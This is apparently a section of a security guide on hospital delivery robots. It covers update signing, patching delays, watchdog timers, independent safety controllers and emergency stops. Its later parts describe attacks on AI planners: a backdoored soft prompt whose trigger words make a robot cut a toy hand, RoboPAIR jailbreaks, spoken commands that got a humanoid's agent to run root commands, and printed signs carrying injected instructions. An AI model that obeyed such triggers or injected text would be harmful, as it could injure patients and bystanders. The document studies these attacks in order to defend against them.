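Analysis of the Hypershell exoskeleton's phone app showed that only a CRC16 checksum protected its updates. The study does not mark this flaw as untested, but it describes no forged update on a real device, and the exoskeleton might make checks that the app's code does not reveal. Buyers should still expect the maker to prove that the exoskeleton rejects forged updates, since forged software could move the wearer's legs.

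### What a valid signature does not prove

A signature shows where software came from but does not prove that it is harmless. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on attacks against laser scanners, notes that malicious code inserted at a supplier before signing will pass every later check. It adds that scanners and other sensors may lack the checks that protect the main computer, and that signatures often do not cover calibration tables. On the example robot, a false calibration table could make a patient one metre away appear to be two metres away, even if every program on the robot were genuine.

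A thief who steals the signing key can sign software for the whole fleet, so makers commonly keep such keys in dedicated hardware that signs files without revealing the key. Makers can also release updates in stages. If a maker updates 5 of its 200 robots and waits two days before continuing, a bad release reaches only 5 robots in that time, whether it results from an attack or a programming mistake. Staging does not stop a thief who can deliver software without using the maker's update server, so robots still need the other checks on who may send them anything.

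### Updating a machine that moves

A software update may change how the example robot brakes. Suppose the robot slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, and the maker reduces this to 1.0, which halves complaints about spilled samples. The stopping distance from full speed, v²/2a, rises from 0.75 to about 1.13 metres. If the robot begins to brake from full speed one metre from a person, the old software stops it with 25 centimetres to spare, but with the new software it is still moving at 0.5 metres per second when it reaches the person. The change needed a new safety test even though nobody attacked the robot and the update's signature was valid.

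The robot should install updates only when it is parked, preferably on its dock, with enough charge to finish. In *Patchlings*, a paper on repairing car software, Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2026) warn that an interrupted update can leave a controller unusable. A common safeguard is to give the robot two storage slots. It runs from one, writes the new version to the other and switches at the next restart. If the new version fails its start-up check, the robot goes back to the old one. Liu and colleagues say that such schemes either leave some risk or make the hardware considerably more expensive. The extra cost is easier to accept on a hospital robot than on millions of small car controllers.

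The robot should raise its rollback counter only after a new version has run properly. If it raises the counter as soon as it has written version 13, it can no longer return to version 12 in the other slot when version 13 fails to start. The planning and motor computers also need compatible versions, so if only one has been updated, the robot should keep its motors off and call for help.

### Rapid patching and safety approval

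Safety engineers approve a particular version of the software, and any change may invalidate their tests. Liu and colleagues report that an update in the car industry often needs months of new validation to satisfy ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics. But security engineers want to install a repair within days, before somebody exploits the flaw.

The number of repairs will probably make the conflict worse. In *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that skilled people with AI tools can now exploit old, neglected flaws at scale, and tells organisations to prepare for a wave of patches. Suppose the example robot's maker needs 90 days for each round of validation and runs one round at a time, so it can complete about four a year. If 12 repairs arrive at even intervals over a year, each round has to cover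 three of them. The robots would remain exposed for an average of about four and a half months after a repair is finished, because it waits about 45 days for the next round and 90 more for the result.

The most useful remedy is to run the safety software on separate hardware, as recommended earlier. If the motor computer enforces the speed limit and the emergency stop whatever the planning computer sends, the maker can patch the planning computer's Wi-Fi program without repeating every braking test, as long as it shows that the patch cannot affect the motor computer. Keeping security repairs separate from new features also helps, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires this where technically feasible. A hospital can then install the repair this week and leave the new route planner until someone has tested it.

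Separation doesn't help when the flaw is in the safety software itself. Liu and colleagues propose small patches whose effects engineers can limit in advance. The maker builds placeholders into the original program, and a patch can replace the code at a placeholder only for chosen tasks and within a time allowance reserved for each. Testers could then focus on those tasks instead of the whole system. On a car-grade test board, the program grew by 6 to 7%, and running a patch added no more than about 4 millionths of a second, in which the example robot would travel 0.006 millimetres.

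The team repaired published flaws this way, but the system has no safety certification, and an assessor might still demand the full set of tests. The maker also has to insert the placeholders before anyone knows where the flaws are. The researchers think the method would suit medical devices and industrial controls, though they tested it only on automotive hardware.

Until a validated repair is ready, the maker can tell the hospital to switch off the affected connection, lower the robots' speed limit or park them. If a published flaw lets a stranger steer a robot, its safety approval does not justify running it as before.

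### How long makers take to repair flaws

Recent cases suggest that repairs on the robot take longer than repairs in the cloud. After the UniBLEed report, Unitree took about two months to fix its cloud and about three or four to release the matching robot software. For the Vision 60, Modern Robotics still found no reported solution 130 days after INCIBE's advisory. These cases may not be typical, because they became news.

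Older evidence suggests a worse record of repairs, but it comes largely from one researcher. Mayoral-Vilches (2022), in *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)*, put the average wait for a repair at several years. His doctoral thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), which draws largely on research from several years earlier, reports that ABB, a large maker of industrial robots, patched some flaws quickly and left others for years, and that MiR and Universal Robots had not repaired some flaws at all. His company, Alias Robotics, had publicised flaws in both MiR's and Universal Robots' products, so he was not a neutral observer. The claim of long delays is still believable because some of the flaws carry dates. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021), which he co-wrote, lists two flaws with 2016 CVE numbers as still open in a Universal Robots controller.

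The same book notes that factories rarely update their robots unless a fault stops production. How long a robot stays exposed therefore depends on the owner's delay as well as the maker's. If the maker takes two months to produce a repair and a hospital waits for the annual service visit to install it, the robot can stay exposed for up to another year.

### The organisation behind the update

A maker cannot repair a component it does not know it uses. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found remote-login software and a permissions program on the Hookii lawnmower that they considered outdated, and linked the permissions program to a flaw that received its identifier in 2021. The HOBOT's Bluetooth software dated from April 2022. An inventory of software components, often called a software bill of materials, lets the maker search for every affected robot when someone publishes a flaw in a shared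 component. The legal minimum in *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements (Annex I in regulation 2024/2847)* (2025), a copy of the technical annex to the European act, covers only the components the product uses directly. Flaws can also occur in the components those depend on, several layers down, so a hospital should ask for the full list. The list needs exact package versions, because Linux distributors often repair an old program without changing its main version number.

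An inventory can reveal only published flaws. The March 2026 researchers did not request CVE numbers for their 38 findings because they doubted that the system leads to repairs. A hospital that relied on the CVE list would not learn about those flaws. The maker therefore needs to hear from researchers directly, through an address that somebody reads. Hypershell told the team that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". Such a reply is a reason for a buyer to choose another product.

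The hospital also needs to know when support ends. If it plans to use the robot for ten years and the maker promises repairs for five, flaws found in the last five years will go unfixed. The promise should cover the sensors and the cloud service, and give an end date rather than a phrase such as "the product's lifetime".

After support ends, the hospital can retire the robot, pay for longer support, or disconnect it from outside networks if it can still work safely. Someone else might take over the repairs, but the robot rejects any software that the original maker has not signed. The maker could arrange in advance for another firm to receive the signing key, or let the owner install a new public key using a switch behind the locked panel. Because a stranger could misuse a poorly designed switch, it should require both a login and physical access to the robot. If a maker closes without a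 plan, someone else may register its lapsed web address and receive the maps and logs that the robots keep sending.

### Replacing the encryption itself

These signatures all rely on mathematical problems that nobody can yet solve in a practical amount of time. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. It singled out software signatures and the hardware that checks them because their algorithms may be hard to change during a device's life.

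The warning does not mean that criminals can now forge robot updates. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms. According to a joint government statement quoted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The agency's deadline of 1 January 2027 for new purchases does not apply to a hospital, because a hospital is not a national security system.

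But a robot bought today may still be at work in 2036, so its signatures have to resist that year's attacks. Buying the newest algorithm may not be enough. Anthropic disclosed the same week that its models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards. Sabin cites independent cryptographers who found that the attack would need far more computing power than older attacks that are already impractical. Anthropic still said it was "somewhat less confident" in both standards over the long run. The sensible response is to make the algorithm replaceable. NIST, the American standards institute, calls this crypto agility, the ability to change algorithms while preserving security and keeping systems running. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* recommends it as part of the same transition.

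A software update can usually supply a new cryptographic method for connections to the cloud. The start-up check is harder to update because its security depends on nobody being able to change it. The maker can build in two signature methods based on unrelated mathematics and require both, so that a forger would have to break both. The maker also has to leave room for larger signatures. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, while an ML-DSA signature takes between 2,420 and 4,627. The larger size hardly matters in an update of several hundred megabytes, but the signature may not fit in the fixed memory of a small motor controller. The NSA therefore tells buyers to look for spare memory and processing power, and to plan for new hardware where an upgrade is impossible. In November, NSA (2026) also joined Australian and American partners in publishing questions about post-quantum readiness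 for buyers to ask their vendors.

### The minimum for updates and support

| Minimum requirement | Failure or risk behind it | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Every computer that affects movement installs only signed software, and the signature covers calibration and speed settings | HOBOT and Hypershell updates; false sensor calibration | Maker |
| An unchangeable start-up check verifies the software before the motors get power | Software altered after installation | Maker |
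| The robot refuses signed versions with known serious flaws | Return to old software | Maker |
| Updates install only while the robot is parked, and a failed update leaves it working or unable to move | Interrupted or mismatched updates | Maker; the hospital sets the times |
| Changes that can affect movement get new safety tests, and the maker supplies interim measures while a serious flaw awaits repair | Longer braking distance; months of validation | Maker; the hospital applies the measures |
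| The maker keeps a component inventory and answers researchers' reports | Hookii's old components; Hypershell's refusal | Maker |
| Support has a written end date, with a plan for the robot afterwards | Flaws that nobody will repair | Maker; the hospital budgets for it |
| The maker can replace keys and encryption methods, or commits to replacing the hardware | Signatures that may fail during the robot's life | Maker |

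The hospital can postpone the last requirement for a robot it will retire within two or three years, since nobody has shown a practical attack on the signatures now in use. Two storage slots are best practice rather than a minimum requirement, because a robot that stays still after a failed update is a nuisance, but a porter can push it out of the way.

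## Stopping safely when a connection fails or is taken over

Software with a valid signature can still be harmful, and a known flaw in a robot can go unrepaired for months. A hospital therefore has to assume that an attacker will one day control the example robot's planning computer or cut the robot off from its supervisors. Patients' safety then depends on the equipment between that computer and the wheels.

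### Timers and stopping distance

A lost-connection timer, which engineers often call a watchdog, restarts each time an expected message arrives. If the timer runs out, the robot brakes. The example robot needs one between the planning computer and the motor computer, because if the planning program crashed, the wheels might keep turning at the last speed it ordered. The robot needs another on the wireless link whenever an operator steers it by hand, because the operator cannot brake for people in its path if commands stop arriving.

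The robot keeps moving at its old speed until the timer runs out and the brakes respond. Suppose this takes 0.6 seconds and the robot then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. From a full speed of 1.5 metres per second, it travels 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 metres before it starts to brake and 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres while braking, for a total of 1.65 metres. If the delay is 0.2 seconds, the total is 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres.

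| Speed | Stopping distance, 0.6 s delay | Stopping distance, 0.2 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.65 m | 1.05 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.93 m | 0.53 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.38 m | 0.18 m |

These distances assume that the person stands still. From full speed, the robot takes 1.6 seconds to stop with the longer delay and 1.2 seconds with the shorter one, so someone walking towards it at 1 metre per second needs another 1.6 or 1.2 metres.

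The maker has to set the timer according to the space available for stopping. If the robot must stop within 1.05 metres and its brakes take 0.05 seconds to respond, the timer has to run out after 0.15 seconds. With a command every 0.05 seconds, the robot would stop after three missing commands in a row. If the radio lost 1% of commands at random, this would happen about once in 14 hours. A timer that stopped the robot after two missing commands would do so about seven times an hour, and somebody would soon ask a technician to turn it off. Real Wi-Fi losses come in bunches, for instance near lifts, so both rates would be higher. A maker who needs a longer timer can lower the robot's speed instead. At about 1.1 metres per second, the robot stops within the same 1.05 metres even with a delay of 0.6 seconds.

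A timer detects only missing commands. An attacker who has stolen the operator's session or controls the planning computer can keep the timer from running out by sending commands on schedule. The timer would not have helped a Vision 60 operator locked out by an attacker who kept sending commands.

### Limits that networked software cannot change

A robot needs a separate safety controller to protect against an attacker who keeps the connection alive. This controller is a small computer or circuit that takes no part in planning. On the example robot, it sits with the motor computer, reads the wheel counters, laser scanner and bumper over its own wires, and can cut the motor power and apply the brakes. Many times a second, it compares the robot's measured movement with a few fixed limits.

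The speed limit should fall as the robot gets closer to a person. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the robot can stop within half a metre only if it is moving at less than about 0.96 metres per second. The controller can therefore enforce a maximum speed for each distance, even if the planning computer sends a command to go faster.

Limiting the motor current limits how hard the robot can push. Accelerating a 60 kg robot at 1.5 m/s² takes 90 newtons, so on a level floor a cap of about 100 newtons (the weight of 10 kg) would let it work but keep it from pinning someone to a wall with much more force than that. The cap does little to soften the first impact, which depends mainly on the robot's mass and speed.

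Limits on where the robot can go are the hardest to make independent of the planning computer, because the robot usually gets its position from that computer. Simple physical means are more reliable. For example, the installer can lay a magnetic strip across the top of a staircase, and the safety controller can brake when its own sensor detects the strip.

The planning computer may command less speed or force than the limits allow, but no message should be able to raise those limits. A technician who needs to change them should have to open the casing and connect a cable. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), similarly requires the maker to set the limits of the safety functions, and bars operators and the machine itself from later making changes that could create a hazard.

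### Safety messages on an untrusted network

Some safety signals have to travel by radio. Suppose the hospital puts a wireless stop button at the nurses' station. If the button transmits only when somebody presses it, an attacker can disable it by jamming the radio, and nobody will notice until they need it. A safer button repeats a "permission to move" signal ten times a second. The robot stops if the signal stops arriving, so jamming the radio also stops the robot.

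The network may still lose, repeat, delay or garble these messages. Engineers therefore put the checks in the devices at the two ends, so that safety doesn't depend on the cables and access points in between. This arrangement is known as a black channel. The button adds a sequence number, the time, the identities of the sender and the intended robot, and a checksum to each message. The robot rejects a message that is out of sequence, too old, meant for another robot or damaged, and it stops if it goes too long without an acceptable one. It also reports the last number it accepted, so that the button can show a warning light when the link is down.

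The time check is needed because numbering the messages does not reveal a steady delay. If every message arrives half a second late, the messages still come in order and at the right rate, but in that half second a robot at full speed travels 0.75 metres, even if its permission to move has been withdrawn. To detect the delay, the two devices need synchronised clocks, or the robot can send the button a fresh random number and time how long the button takes to return it.

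All these checks are designed to catch accidental errors. A forger can compute a matching checksum and predict the next number, so the button also has to add a code calculated from the whole message and a secret key that only the button and the robot hold. A guess at a 64-bit code has about a 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ chance of being right. The calculation has to include the number and the time, or an attacker could attach new ones to an old message. The code does not protect the robot if an attacker has taken over the device that holds the key, so the robot still needs its own limits.

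### Experiments on the Raven II surgical robot

The difference between accident and attack was already visible in experiments on the Raven II, a research robot whose arms copy the hand movements of a surgeon at a distant console. Its builders had prepared for failures. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes a separate safety processor that monitors a regular signal from the control software and triggers an emergency stop if the signal stops. *Raven* (2019), an overview of the platform, adds that the control software runs 1,000 times a second and that this hardware is meant to catch software failures reliably.

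In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) put an attacking computer between the console and a robot that 20 engineering students used to move rubber blocks around a pegboard. When the computer shuffled the students' commands, the robot skipped those that arrived out of order, and its arms jerked. When it delayed commands by a random 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, three participants took about five to nine times as long as they had without delay. Numbering the commands did not prevent the team from overriding the operator completely. The team could also trigger the emergency stop with a single message.

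These were simplified tasks on a research machine, with no patients, so they don't measure the risk in an operating theatre. Bonaci and colleagues also found that existing security methods could prevent some of the attacks without noticeably slowing the robot.

Later researchers attacked the control software and built detectors that predict the arm's next movement and raise an alarm before a suspicious command reaches the motors. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, point out that such detectors miss false position reports from the arm. They studied these false reports, along with altered commands and changes made to the motor signal after the robot's safety checks. They added the false data to recordings of a real Raven II, whereas Bonaci and colleagues had attacked a moving arm.

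Their detector could catch a sudden jump well below 1 millimetre, the largest error they consider clinically acceptable, but gradual changes were much harder to catch. A detector that examines 0.227 seconds at a time misses any joint error that grows by less than about 0.77 degrees a second. An error growing at 0.7 degrees a second could therefore reach 7 degrees after ten seconds without being detected. Making the detector more sensitive would cause more false alarms, and it makes 15,850 decisions an hour. If one in 1,000 were a false alarm, it would interrupt the surgeon about 16 times an hour.

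On the delivery robot, the safety controller therefore has to be the last check before the motors, and it has to measure the wheels' movement itself. A fixed speed limit also has an advantage over a detector of unusual behaviour, because it stops the robot equally reliably whether it speeds up gradually or suddenly.

### When stopping is dangerous

Braking is usually the right response for a stable robot on a level floor, but some robots need power to stay where they are. *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* (Giaretta and Loutfi, 2024) describes a two-legged robot that uses a gyroscope to balance. An attacker who disables the gyroscope makes the robot fall. Slowing the gyroscope's readings might have the same effect and be harder to detect. An emergency stop that cuts all power would also make the robot fall. If the centre of gravity of a 41 kg humanoid such as Unitree's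 G1 drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 200 joules, three times the kinetic energy of the delivery robot at full speed.

A walking robot therefore needs to kneel or sit before it switches off, and its balance sensors, leg motors and control program must keep working while it does so. This makes its safety controller larger and harder to test. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found much less work on cybersecurity than on handling falls and hardware failures. Methods for handling a broken sensor may not work when an attacker controls the sensor's readings.

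A window-cleaning robot should stop its wheels but keep its suction on, and it should have a battery and a safety rope in case the power fails. A surgical arm has to hold its instrument still. The Raven II surgical robot, for example, has brakes that engage on the first three joints of each arm when the power goes off. Holding still is safer than moving at random, but the instrument may be gripping tissue, so the surgical team also needs a way to release and withdraw it by hand.

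Even the delivery robot can stop in the wrong place, such as a lift doorway or a fire door. Its response should depend on what has failed:

| Event | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Wi-Fi or cloud connection fails during automatic driving | Slow down, then finish the trip or park at the side of the corridor | The robot can still detect people by itself |
| The operator's link fails during steering by hand | Brake at once | Nobody is controlling the robot |
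| Commands from the planning computer stop | Brake at once | The robot has no route |
| The laser scanner or safety controller fails | Cut the motor power and apply the brakes | The robot may no longer detect people |
| A connection returns | Discard old orders and wait for new ones | An old order could start the robot unexpectedly |

An attacker can exploit any rule that makes a robot stop. A jammer can set off the timers, and an attacker with a stolen fleet account can send a stop command to every robot at once. If 25 robots stopped in the corridors during a fire, they could block an evacuation. Parking at the side of the corridor reduces this risk, but an attacker may still manage to stop a robot in a doorway, so staff need to be able to release the brakes by hand and push it away. Frequent false stops can also lead staff to bypass the timers.

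Giaretta and Loutfi suggest that some robots could compensate for an attack instead of stopping. If an attacker speeds up one wheel of a four-wheeled robot, the robot could speed up the opposite wheel to keep straight, or stop the other three and spin in place. They have not tested either idea, and a 60 kg robot spinning next to a patient would be unsafe. A brake that can stop all the wheels, whatever each wheel's controller is doing, would be better for the delivery robot.

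### The knife test at IROS 2026

In October 2026, news reports described a robot that attacked a model of a human hand after someone used a secret word. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) described a humanoid that stabbed the hand. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) more accurately described a fruit-slicing robot that cut it. Both reports were based on *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), which the team presented at IROS, a large robotics conference. The team used a robot arm on a wheeled base, a toy knife and a toy hand.

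A language model planned each robot's actions. The model ran unmodified on a central server, and each robot added a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that adapted the model to that robot's job. The researchers assumed that an attacker could supply the soft prompt's training data or carry out the training. They altered about a tenth of the training examples so that certain trigger words would produce a harmful plan. Without a trigger word, the robot planned normally.

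In tests on seven language models, a trigger produced all the harmful steps between 97.3% and 100% of the time. With ordinary requests, the models scored at least 99.4% on the study's measure of normal behaviour. In a household simulator, five of the altered models completed about as many tasks on average as the unaltered ones, so testing the robot on everyday tasks would probably not have revealed the attack.

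These percentages describe written plans, not cuts made by a robot. The paper gives no success rate for the physical test, and *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows one harmful and one harmless run on the real machine. The models were also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Al Nahian and colleagues write that their demonstration shows the threat "can be fatal", but a test with a toy knife can't establish that. The test does show that an ordinary robot arm will carry out such a plan if nothing stops it.

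Most of the safeguards described so far would have made no difference. The connection was working, so a timer would not have run out. A signature on the soft prompt would have been valid if the supplier had signed it without knowing about the altered data. A speed limit would have given a person more time to pull away, but the knife could still have cut them. A force limit low enough to spare a finger would probably also have prevented the robot from slicing an apple.

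A limit on where the blade can move is the one most likely to have prevented the injury. The safety controller could allow the blade to move only above the chopping board, inside a guard, and cut the power whenever the guard is open. The guard could not close around a person's arm, so the knife could not start while someone was reaching in. The language model could still send a command to cut a hand, but the command would have no effect. The researchers did not test such a guard, and it would make the robot less convenient to use. A later paper, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), proposes a second language model that checks each step of a plan. This could help where a guard is impractical, but the second model is not independent in the same sense as a guard.

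A hidden trigger could make the delivery robot's planner command full speed towards a bed. The robot's safety controller would block that command, as it would any command to drive that fast so close to something.

### The emergency stop in European law

An emergency stop should work without software. On the example robot, a large red button opens the circuit that supplies the motors. Springs apply the brakes, and electricity holds them off during normal driving, so the robot brakes whenever it loses power.

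Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III to the machinery regulation requires the emergency stop to be "available and operational at all times, regardless of the operating mode". People must be able to see and reach its control quickly. The emergency stop must halt the hazardous process as fast as possible "without creating additional risks", which is a constraint for a robot that falls when it loses power. The stop must last until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. The emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them. The section exempts machines on which such a device would not reduce the risk.

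Section 1.2.6 covers failures of the power supply or network connection. Neither a failure nor the return of the connection may create a hazard. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop anything it is holding, and it must still obey a stop command it has already received. Its protective devices must stay fully effective or trigger a stop. A robot that drives slowly back to its dock when its connection fails can comply if it still detects people, because the section does not require every machine to halt.

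The emergency stop rule has a gap for mobile robots. European Union law exempts the travelling function of mobile machinery from all of section 1.2.4 and regulates driving through separate rules on braking, detecting people and, for remote-controlled machines, stopping when a validation signal does not arrive in time. A maker could argue that the law does not strictly require an emergency stop button that stops the wheels, but a robot that drives among patients should have one anyway.

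### Whether an emergency stop should require a login

The argument for requiring a login to send a stop command is that an open command is easy to abuse. A single message stopped the Raven II, and anyone on the Vision 60's own Wi-Fi could trigger its emergency stop. A thief might stop a delivery robot in a quiet corridor to steal its medicines, or a prankster might stop it for fun.

However, a person in danger has no time to log in before pressing the stop button. If entering a code took four seconds, the example robot would travel six metres at full speed in that time. Patients and visitors, who are the most likely to need the button, have no account, and a nurse may have forgotten the code. A login would also be hard to reconcile with a rule that the stop must always be available.

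It is reasonable for a single delivery robot to obey any stop command, even one it cannot verify, because a false stop usually does less harm than a missed one. This reasoning does not extend to a surgical arm, a walking robot, or a command that reaches a whole fleet.

The two sides are mostly concerned with different kinds of stop. A button on the robot stops only that robot, and a person has to stand next to the robot to press it, so the button should never require a login. The drawers can stay locked and the robot can raise an alarm, so a thief would gain little by pressing it. A remote stop can affect many robots from a distance, so the robots should accept it only from devices that hold a valid key. The wireless button at the nurses' station can authenticate automatically, so the nurse only has to press it. If the button's key expires, its permission messages become invalid and the robots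 stop, which is inconvenient but safe. Restarting a robot is rarely urgent, so requiring a login for that is reasonable.

### The minimum for safe failure

| Minimum requirement | Failure or risk behind it | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate controller limits speed, force and area, and no networked software can change the limits | A subverted planner, as in MuTRAP | Maker; the installer sets up the areas |
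| That controller measures movement with its own sensors and is the last check before the motors | False reports and late changes on the Raven II | Maker |
| The robot responds safely to the loss of every connection it needs, with timers based on measured stopping distances | Crashed software, lost Wi-Fi and jamming | Maker; the installer tests it on site |
| Safety messages that leave the casing carry a number, a time check and a code made with a secret key | The Raven II takeover | Maker |
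| A stop button on the robot works without a login, a network or the planning computer | A person in danger who has no account | Maker; the hospital keeps it within reach |
| Remote stops come only from devices with a valid key, and no robot restarts by itself after an emergency stop | Single-message stops on the Raven II; the Vision 60's open stop | Maker; the hospital looks after the devices |
| The maker defines a safe way to stop for each situation, and staff can free or move a stopped robot by hand | Falls, dropped loads and blocked exits | Maker; the hospital trains its staff |

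A robot needs only the limits that match the harm it can do. A light, slow robot that cannot push hard enough to hurt anyone needs no separate limit on force. On a delivery robot, detectors like those for the Raven II are best practice rather than a minimum requirement, because fixed limits prevent the worst collisions even when an attack goes undetected.

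## Instructions hidden in what the robot sees and hears

The safety controller can keep the example robot from ramming a patient, but it cannot check whether the robot should be opening the medicine drawer or which ward it should be visiting. The planning computer makes those decisions, partly from what the sensors pick up in the corridor. Anyone walking past can change that input, for example by taping a sheet of paper to a wall. The surroundings are therefore a connection to the robot, as Wi-Fi is, but the hospital cannot protect them with a password.

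### False signals to sensors

Robots that work outdoors often find their position by satellite. The receiver calculates its position from the timing of faint radio signals, so a nearby transmitter can imitate those signals at higher power and produce a false position. Aircraft have the same weakness. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report from June 2026, reports that VicOne's chief executive cited forged satellite signals that affected more than 800 flights at several Indian airports.

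A laser scanner measures distance by sending out a pulse of light and timing its return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a false return that arrives ten billionths of a second early makes an object seem 1.5 metres nearer than it is. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which attackers used this weakness to add nonexistent objects to a vehicle's view.

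The usual defence is to compare sensors that work on different principles. If someone moves a ceiling marker and the example robot seems to jump four metres in a second, the wheel counters will show a movement of at most 1.5 metres, the farthest the robot can travel in that time. Gradual deception is harder to detect. If the wheel counters can be wrong by up to 1% of the distance travelled, the robot has to tolerate a disagreement of half a metre after 50 metres without another reference, and an attacker can shift its apparent position by that much unnoticed.

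The robot should brake if either the laser scanner or the camera detects a person nearby. To cause a collision, an attacker must then make both sensors miss the person at the same time, while tricking only one can cause no more than a needless stop. This rule produces more false alarms, since a false detection by either sensor stops the robot. A second camera would add little, because the same misleading image would appear in both.

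VicOne's chief executive also says that hardly any CVE records cover attacks on sensors. A hospital that searches the CVE list for its robot will therefore probably find no sensor attacks, even if the robot is easy to deceive.

### How pictures and words become movement

The camera model on the example robot only sorts objects into people, beds, trolleys and signs. Suppose the maker replaces it with a newer kind of model, so that a nurse can say "take this to Ward 4" and the robot can read the ward signs. A vision-language model writes a plan from a picture and an order, and ordinary software carries it out. A vision-language-action model produces the movements itself.

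In both kinds, one part of the model converts the picture into lists of numbers, and another breaks the order into word fragments and converts them into the same kind of list. A language model then processes all the lists together and predicts what should come next. In a vision-language-action model, the maker typically divides each movement into a fixed number of steps, and the model predicts steps instead of words. If 256 steps covered the example robot's speeds from 0 to 1.5 metres per second, each would be about 6 millimetres per second.

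The language model processes a nurse's order and the text on a poster as lists of numbers in the same calculation, with no reliable label showing which came from somebody entitled to give orders. Speech has the same problem, because speech recognition turns a visitor's sentence into the same sort of text as a nurse's. The model can learn to guess which words to act on, but guessing does not authenticate their source.

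The robot cannot ignore all text, because some of it is there to keep people safe. A sign may be a genuine warning that should override the user's order, an irrelevant advertisement or an attack, and all three reach the model as pixels. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem trust boundary confusion.

### Attacks through orders and speech

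The first well-known attacks on such robots were jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that automates jailbreaking. One language model writes a request, the robot's model responds, a third model scores the response from one to ten, and the first uses the score to improve its next request. RoboPAIR also checks that the robot could carry out the request.

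The RoboPAIR attack had a 100% success rate on three systems, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey. The attackers had full access to a self-driving model, partial access to a wheeled Jackal robot, and no inside access to a Unitree Go2. The harmful actions included blocking emergency exits and deliberately colliding with people. But the attacker in these tests was the person giving the orders, so requiring a login would have kept a stranger out.

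A login helps less if the robot listens to anyone who speaks. *BadRobot*, a study presented in 2025, obtained harmful actions from robot arms through ordinary spoken interaction. In December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao described a spoken attack that went further in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker conference in Germany. They had manipulated the AI agent in Unitree's G1 humanoid, which used a ChatGPT model to turn voice commands into actions. According to *39C3*, heise online's report on the talk, they used carefully chosen sentences to make the agent run operating system commands with root access. An intruder could then watch through the robot's head camera.

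The published accounts of the talk do not include a success rate, but one success is enough to show that the design is flawed. A model that translates instructions such as "wave" into movements does not need to run operating system commands, especially with root access. Better training might have made the model refuse those particular sentences, but they would have been harmless if it had lacked that access.

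The team also found other ways into the G1, including a cloud flaw that exposed any G1 connected to the internet. The robot's radio remote control had no encryption and very weak authentication, and Unitree said it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware. So fixing the voice agent alone would not have made the robot safe.

### Attacks through signs and patterns

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model is only supposed to read. For a robot, that material can be a printed sign, so the attacker doesn't need an account or a radio.

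Burbano and colleagues tested this on a small robotic car with another vehicle parked directly in front of it, so the right decision was to stop. Without a sign, the car's model, GPT-4o, wrongly decided to proceed 4% of the time. This rose to 88% with a printed sign on the other vehicle and 93% with a sign beside the road. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the vehicle and 42% with the sign beside the road. In one case GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a collision but still treated the sign as evidence that it was safe. The attackers could not see inside the model, but they could send it questions beforehand and knew the instructions its maker had given it. The team scored the models' decisions on pictures from the car's camera rather than counting collisions.

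*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) assumed a weaker attacker, who knew only public facts such as the system's name and could not query the model or see the user's orders. On a real ground vehicle, printed text still changed the output of six models 80% to 98% of the time. The rate fell from at least 81% at one metre to between 5% and 36% at five metres, but a robot driving towards a sign will soon be close to it. The study counted an attack as successful if the output contained the word the attacker wanted, which is a looser test than whether the robot moved dangerously. Neither team's account of its physical tests gives the number of runs.

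In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a real workspace where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They placed one of 20 hostile notes or a harmless one on the table and asked three models for a plan. The arm did not move. Of the 5,670 trials, 5,400 used a hostile note. These notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The attack required no access to the models.

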